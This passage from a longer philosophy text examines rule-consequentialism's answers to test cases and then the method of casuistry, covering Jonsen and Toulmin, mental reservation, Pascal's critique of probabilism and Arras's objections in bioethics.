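| | Following the code | Breaking it | Verdict |
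|---|---|---|---|
| **Lifejackets** | 1 life, plus the value of doing her fair share | 10 lives | Break it if doing her share is worth less than 9 lives |
| **Fishing** | The value of caring for the environment | Extra income for the village | Break it if the income is worth more |
| **Gremlin** | Headaches, and no virtue | No headaches | Break it |
| **Surgeon** | 1 life, plus the value of acting justly | 5 lives | Follow it if acting justly is worth more than 4 lives |

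Jumping at noon is not a virtue, because a habit that only causes headaches fails the test of desirability. Suikkanen's answer to the gremlin is therefore principled, but his answers about the ship and the surgeon depend on how much value acting from virtue has. He admits that the theory turns into act-consequentialism if that value is small and into rule-consequentialism if it is large. He would set the value by seeing which amount best fits people's convictions.

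This brings back the problem of thresholds. If acting justly is worth 20 lives to the surgeon, she must not kill her patient to save 20 people but must kill him to save 22. The explanation is also strange from the patient's point of view, since the deciding reason to spare him is the value, relative to her, of her acting justly.

Podgorski had already considered theories on which the code provides only some of a person's reasons, and pointed out that if those reasons are ever decisive, duds can still change what she ought to do. Suikkanen's theory seems open to this objection. He describes a parent who has promised to take his two children to the park and could do slightly more good by taking the neighbours' three children instead. On Suikkanen's theory, the parent should keep his promise because trustworthiness is a virtue. But suppose a gremlin would cause a catastrophe if trustworthiness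 became nearly universal, which it never will. Trustworthiness then fails the first test and is no longer a virtue, so the theory implies that the parent should break his promise and take the neighbours' children.

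## Casuistry, or reasoning from settled cases

Casuists reason from settled cases rather than from the ideal code that rule-consequentialists use. "Casuistry" also means making clever excuses. *The ‘new art of lying’* (2009) traces that meaning to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when opponents of the Catholic casuists, especially the Jesuits, accused them of using sophistry to defend lax and absurd conclusions. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the bioethicist and former Jesuit priest Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that the method was sound and that only its abuse deserved the bad name.

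### From the clear case to the doubtful one

The old casuists solved a great many cases without writing down how they did it, so Jonsen and Toulmin had to infer the method from the solutions. Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, sets out the steps from their book and from Jonsen's later papers. A casuist proceeds roughly like this:

1. She decides what kind of question the case raises. For medical cases, Jonsen suggested looking at the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the quality of life and outside matters such as scarce resources.
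2. She describes the circumstances. Medieval casuists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), asked where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom and to whom.
3. She identifies the maxims, which here means the short rules that people cite in such cases, such as "persons have a right to take their own risks".
4. She finds a paradigm, which is a case with clear facts, a rule that plainly applies and a verdict that hardly anyone would dispute.
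5. She compares the new case with paradigms on either side of it and asks which of the differences matter.
6. She gives a verdict and says how confident she is. Her confidence falls as the case moves further from the paradigm.

Jonsen changed the order of the steps from paper to paper, and he wondered whether "methodology" was too formal a word for them.

Casuists trust verdicts about paradigm cases more than they trust any theory. Arras (2017) explains in *Methods in bioethics* that people are surer that killing someone without his consent is wrong than of why it is wrong. If an attractive principle implied otherwise, a casuist would usually drop it. But casuists disagree about what principles are. Those whom Arras calls "hard-core" think a principle merely summarises the verdicts people have already reached, a view close to particularism. "Soft-core" casuists think a principle can also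 guide and correct people's judgements, and that paradigms are the cases in which its truth is easiest to see.

### Answering a pursuer or a court

The casuists' work on lying shows how a verdict can change with the circumstances. Their rule was that nobody may lie, and a merchant who swears that a lame horse is sound would be a clear case of breaking it. The buyer is entitled to the truth, the merchant profits from deceiving him, and nothing forces the merchant to sell.

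Now suppose that the questioner is a man with a sword who wants to know where your friend is. Raymond of Peñafort, who wrote a handbook for confessors in the thirteenth century, advised the householder to say nothing. If silence would give the friend away, he should change the subject, and if that failed he could use words with two meanings. His example was the Latin *non est hic*, which can mean either "he is not here" or "he does not eat here". (Kant ruled out such escapes by stipulating that the householder must answer yes or no.)

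Another settled case, on the other side, concerned a priest asked what he had heard in confession. Casuists agreed that he must not reveal it. They also let him say that he knew nothing, because people understand that a priest answers only about what he is free to tell. Like the priest, the householder has a secret to keep from a questioner with no right to it, but the murderer will not realise that the householder's answer leaves something out.

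Courts posed a harder problem. In Elizabethan England it was treason for a Jesuit to be in the country, and people who sheltered priests risked death. At the trial of the Jesuit Robert Southwell in 1595, a young woman testified that he had taught her how to answer officers who asked whether she had seen a priest. She could swear that she had not, as long as she silently added that she had not seen one for the purpose of telling them. Southwell defended this by imagining that the French king had invaded, that the queen was hiding in a private house, and that only Edward Coke, the Attorney General prosecuting him, knew where she was. Would Coke refuse to deny knowing this under oath if refusing would betray her?

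This is excellent casuistry. Coke would have liked the judges to compare the woman with a witness who lies to a lawful court, and Southwell compared her with a subject protecting her queen from an invader. But Southwell's analogy works only if an English court had as little right to ask about priests as an invader had to ask about the queen, and the two men disagreed about that. The court convicted Southwell, and he was hanged.

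A casuist around 1600 might have arranged the cases like this:

| Who asks | Settled case it most resembles | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer asks whether a horse is sound | The dishonest merchant | Tell the truth | Certain |
| A lawful judge asks a witness about a theft | Perjury | Tell the truth | Certain |
| A man with a sword asks where your friend is | The priest and the confession | Mislead him with ambiguous words if silence fails | High |
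| A court that executes priests asks where one is | Disputed, since it could be the lawful judge or the man with the sword | Ambiguous words, or perhaps a silent addition | Defensible, with serious opinion against it |

The dispute over silent additions was about what theologians called mental reservation. The Catholic reference site New Advent distinguishes wide from strict reservation. In wide reservation, a listener could in principle work out the true meaning from the words or the situation, as with *non est hic*. In strict reservation, the speaker completes the sentence in his head, and nobody else could work out the meaning. The canon lawyer Navarrus defended the strict kind in the sixteenth century, and the Jesuit Thomas Sanchez stated it most clearly. Paul Laymann, a Jesuit of equal or greater standing, rejected it.

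Laymann had the better case. The casuists had moved from a priest whose meaning everyone understands to an ambiguous word that an alert pursuer might see through, and then to a sentence that the speaker completes silently. Each step resembles the one before it, but once silent additions count, any falsehood can be made true and the rule against lying no longer forbids anything. Comparing a new case only with its nearest neighbour can lead to this kind of drift, as can judging each gift from a supplier only by the last one. Jonsen and Toulmin's method guards against it by sending the casuist back to the original paradigm, the dishonest merchant, who could also have said that the horse was sound and silently added "last year".

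In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned strict mental reservation. According to Academic.ru's *Doctrine of mental reservation*, the wide kind remained orthodox, and Alphonsus Liguori, an influential eighteenth-century moral theologian, defended it again.

### Eleven commissioners

Jonsen and Toulmin had a modern reason for their interest in casuistry. *Bioethics* records that they served together from 1975 to 1978 on the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, Jonsen as one of its eleven commissioners and Toulmin as a consultant. Congress had asked the commission to find principles for research on human beings. Its members came from medicine, psychology, law, philosophy and theology, among other fields, and had very different moral outlooks.

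According to Jonsen and Toulmin, the commissioners began with plain examples of cruelty, harm, fairness and generosity and moved on to the difficult kinds of research. They mostly agreed about what to recommend but disagreed about why, and once the discussion turned to principles, "they went their separate ways". The Commission's best-known publication, the Belmont Report, which researchers still use, sets out three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice). Jonsen said that it was written at the end, long after the members had agreed on the issues.

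The Belmont Report's introduction complicates this story. It traces the report to four days of discussion in February 1976, before the Commission had made most of its recommendations, and to monthly meetings over nearly four years. The members may well have settled the wording of the principles last, but they had been discussing principles for much of the time they were deciding cases, and it is hard to tell which influenced the other.

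Braunack-Mayer objects that Jonsen and Toulmin describe what they saw the commissioners doing but never report what the other members thought they were doing. She also doubts that the Commission shows how ordinary people reason, since its members were experts discussing problems that few people ever face. James Gaffney, reviewing *The Abuse of Casuistry*, finds it hard to see why anyone would call the Commission's procedure casuistry. The commissioners lacked the church, body of law and library of earlier cases that the historical casuists shared.

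Even if Jonsen and Toulmin's account is accurate, it supports a weaker conclusion than they wanted. *Theory and Bioethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the question of whether agreement on cases shows that people are not applying theories. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both condemn an experiment that injures prisoners without their consent, each by applying her own theory. The Commission's experience still shows that people can settle a practical question without agreeing on the theory behind it, which matters a great deal to anyone who writes regulations.

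To get better evidence about everyday reasoning, Braunack-Mayer interviewed fifteen family doctors in South Australia in 1993, each for about an hour, and asked them to describe an ethical problem from their work. Two recordings were too poor to use. The doctors compared the problem at hand with stories from their own experience, but they often lacked a clear paradigm to compare it with. One doctor, after more than thirty years in practice, said that people simply learn from experience how to handle such situations. The doctors were a small group of volunteers, but the finding suggests that people are most likely to leave out the most distinctive part of casuistry, the comparison with a paradigm.

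### Pascal and the probable opinion

Blaise Pascal, the mathematician, sympathised with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement opposed to the Jesuits. In his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), a genial Jesuit proudly explains what his order's books allow. A man may, for instance, swear that he has not done something, meaning that he did not do it before he was born. A gentleman may not fight a duel, but he may stroll to the field where his challenger expects him and defend himself if attacked. The commander who bombs a railway yard on market day reasons in the same way.

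Pascal's more serious target was probabilism, a theory associated with the Dominican Bartolomé de Medina. It held that people who were unsure whether a law forbade something could do it if there was a "probable" opinion that it was permitted, even if the opposing arguments were stronger. "Probable" meant that a reasonable person could defend the opinion, not that it was likely to be true. An opinion could be probable because of the arguments for it (intrinsic probability) or because a respected author held it (extrinsic probability).

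The theory had a humane purpose. It seems harsh to bind people by a law that is truly doubtful, and a confessor should not refuse forgiveness to someone who followed a respectable authority just because the confessor prefers a stricter one. But if one author's approval is enough, more acts become permissible as the number of authors grows. Suppose each casuist independently has a one in ten chance of approving some dubious act. The chance that at least one approves it is 10% with one casuist, 88% with twenty and 99.5% with fifty. With enough casuists, almost everything becomes permissible, even if nine in ten condemn each act. Strict mental reservation is a real example, since Navarrus and Sanchez had made it probable regardless of what Laymann thought.

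In 1694 the Jesuit Gabriel Daniel replied that Pascal had misled his readers by leaving out the restrictions that Sanchez placed on such answers. He suggested that Pascal had practised mental reservation himself. The reply has some force, because a rule for priests facing execution sounds ridiculous when that context is left out. Jonsen defended the casuists by arguing that they constantly read and criticised each other, so mistakes tended to get corrected. If so, their opinions were not independent, and the invented figures exaggerate the danger. But Laymann's criticism did not settle the matter, and the pope condemned strict reservation more than twenty years after Pascal had made it notorious.

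Modern casuists can avoid much of Pascal's charge by dropping probabilism, the view that a person may act on any defensible verdict. Casuistry doesn't depend on that view, and a person could instead act only on the verdict with the best support. The remaining complaint would be that clever people can find a helpful analogy for anything.

A recent scandal supports this. The 2009 Murphy Report, from an Irish government inquiry into child abuse by priests in Dublin, described how Cardinal Desmond Connell had used mental reservation. He had told journalists that diocesan funds "are not" used to compensate victims, although the diocese had once lent a priest money for that purpose. He later explained that he had not said "were not". The Catholic magazine Commonweal argues that casuistry, used in good faith, can identify what was wrong with the deception and Pascal's mockery cannot, though it admits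 that it is tempting to conclude that Pascal was right.

A casuist could do this by returning to the priest and the confession. The priest protects a penitent from someone with no right to know, whereas the cardinal was protecting his own institution from people who had a right to know, so the analogy fails on both counts. This is a better criticism than saying he lied, because it would still apply if every word had been literally true. The comparison helps only if someone makes it honestly, though, and the cardinal had a motive not to. An absolute ban on misleading people would have been easier for him to apply and harder to get around.

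### Settled cases and settled prejudices

Pascal thought casuists could evade the rules. Modern critics worry more that casuists are bound by their paradigm cases, which may be settled only because a society has stopped questioning them. Arras says that casuistry would then "merely refine our prejudices".

His own worked example gives some reason for concern. Robert Johnson was born twelve weeks early to a mother addicted to drugs, and after ten months of intensive care he weighed 6.6 pounds. He had needed a breathing machine and suffered strokes and seizures. The doctors felt they were torturing him, but his parents still hoped he would come home and wanted everything done. The team compared his case with two paradigms. In the first, well-informed and well-meaning parents decide about their child's treatment. In the second, which the unit had faced some years earlier, parents insisted on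 painful surgery for a dying baby because they thought it was God's will, and the staff refused. The team decided that Robert's case was closer to the second.

They may well have been right. But their settled case was a decision the staff themselves had made against an earlier family's wishes. Robert's parents had no part in making it a precedent, and they could reasonably have asked why it should count for more than the usual rule about parents.

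Professions can also be wrong about which facts matter. Arras describes how in 1963 a cancer researcher, Chester Southam, and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 frail elderly patients, many of whom were unable to consent. Southam had government funding and the backing of his profession, and leading journalists mocked his critics. New York's Board of Regents nevertheless found him guilty of unprofessional conduct. By the standards he had learned, the patients' wishes hardly mattered. A casuist who took her paradigms from the leading researchers of the 1950s would have learned to leave out patients' wishes too, as the doctor with the extra tube of blood did.

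Arras gives casuists several replies. A society's cases usually contain a mix of values, and a critic can use some of them against others. Martin Luther King addressed white racists as a fellow Christian and appealed to values they already claimed to hold. Casuistry also has no fixed political direction. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a law against gay sex. Justice Blackmun dissented, citing earlier decisions about contraception, abortion and pornography in the home, and the Court adopted his conclusion in 2003. Finally, people who reason from principles are often no better at seeing injustice. For centuries, philosophers believed in equal respect while leaving women in a private sphere where it did not apply.

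These replies show that casuists can criticise their own society, but not that the method helps them do so. Blackmun's opponents had the same precedents, and he also relied on a general principle of liberty from Mill. Arras himself thinks the problem of power is harder to answer. Those with the most authority usually have the most influence over which verdicts count as settled, and a casuist who only interprets those verdicts may never ask who settled them.

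Jonsen came to accept that principles from theology, law and moral theory could guide and correct casuists. Arras agrees with this direction and suggests absorbing casuistry into reflective equilibrium, the method Hooker uses to defend rule-consequentialism. Allowing principles to correct casuists answers most of the charge of prejudice, since a principle of consent could have overturned Southam's paradigms. But it also makes casuistry less distinctive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moderate casuistry is hard to tell apart from the ordinary application of principles to cases.

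### Compared with rule-consequentialism

Casuistry's great advantage over a code is that it makes people ask about the circumstances of a case. Take the hospital clerk whose printout shows two missed appointments. His rule requires him to check only whether the patient came. A casuist would also have to ask why she did not and how she would have got there, and either question could have led the clerk to the broken lift. A casuist also compares her with clear cases. A patient who forgot twice should clearly be removed, and one who was in a coma clearly should not, so the casuist has a reason to find out which she is more like.

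Jonsen and Toulmin's approach also affects how people learn. Arras recommends teaching with long, real cases in sequence, because philosophers invent cases to make a theoretical point and leave out everything else. Textbook cases also come labelled with terms such as "confidentiality", so students get no practice in working out what a situation is about. He adds that hospital case reports usually give the doctor's view and omit what nurses and social workers saw. In Robert's case, a nurse said that she had to apologise to him each time she put in a needle.

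But looking for the right category can itself be a distraction. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* describes a dispute between Jonsen and the philosopher Richard Zaner about consultants who advise on hard decisions in hospitals.

The paper reports Zaner's objection that sorting cases into types puts talking ahead of listening. A consultant who hears that a family wants to continue treatment may think "this will be a futility case" before she has met anyone. Zaner would rather ask the family questions until they find a decision they can live with. Critics have the same worry about rules, and it applies to any casuist who picks her paradigm too early.

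The casuist also has to realise that there is a case. Arras notes that health professionals mostly choose which problems bioethicists discuss, and that feminists have complained about what gets left out, such as the unequal treatment of women as patients. The doctors Braunack-Mayer interviewed talked about problems they had already recognised, so her interviews cannot show whether casuists recognise more problems. The clerk might handle a doubtful case well and still treat each line on his printout as routine.

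Casuistry is also less predictable than a code. In 1985 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered Claire Conroy, a patient with severe dementia kept alive by a feeding tube. The obvious precedent was Karen Quinlan, whose family had won the right to have her taken off a respirator in 1976. Conroy's case was different if the deciding feature of Quinlan's was the respirator or her permanent unconsciousness, but similar if it was her hopeless prognosis and the small benefit of treatment. Quinlan's case does not settle which of these features mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that little can usefully be said about how to choose between competing analogies. Courts can still resolve such cases because judges have the authority to decide and their decisions bind later courts, but casuists outside the law have neither advantage.

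Careful comparisons can also mislead. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for the inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath, and the other watches him drown there without helping. Since the men seem equally wicked, Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan called this kind of inference the "additive fallacy", because a difference that does not matter in one pair of cases may matter in another. To know when a comparison carries over, a casuist needs a general view of how the relevant features interact, which is something like a theory.

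Neither method is clearly better for justifying decisions in public. A rule-consequentialist can publish her rules in advance, so a patient can find out how many appointments she may miss. A casuist can tell her afterwards that she was more like one earlier patient than another, which is little help when she is deciding whether to cancel. But few patients could check the estimates behind the rule, and people find analogies easier to follow. Members of a New York task force on surrogate motherhood disagreed about much else but agreed that paying surrogates amounted to selling babies. Arras suggests that the losers in such a dispute may also feel less aggrieved, because nobody has rejected their deepest principles.

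Most seriously, casuistry can overlook the consequences of accepting a general permission. In 1996 a US appeals court held that dying patients have a right to a doctor's help in ending their lives, a decision the Supreme Court reversed in 1997. The appeals court reasoned from earlier decisions about contraception, abortion and the refusal of treatment, and declined to consider where the new right might lead. Critics feared that doctors would extend the practice to patients who had not asked for it, or help people whose real problem was untreated pain or depression. Arras says only that a responsible policy has to take such fears seriously, not that the critics were right. A casuist can judge each patient's case correctly without considering these wider effects, but a rule-consequentialist has to consider them because she judges a permission by what happens when a whole society accepts it.

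A rule-consequentialist may still need casuistry to apply her code. Her rule to prevent disasters does not define a disaster, and Woollard expects some cases to remain unsettled. People would have to learn what counts as a disaster from examples, such as lying to save a life or refusing to kill one patient to save five, and decide new cases by comparison. In those cases the code would be as unpredictable as casuistry, though someone with only a small promise to keep could still rely on the rule.
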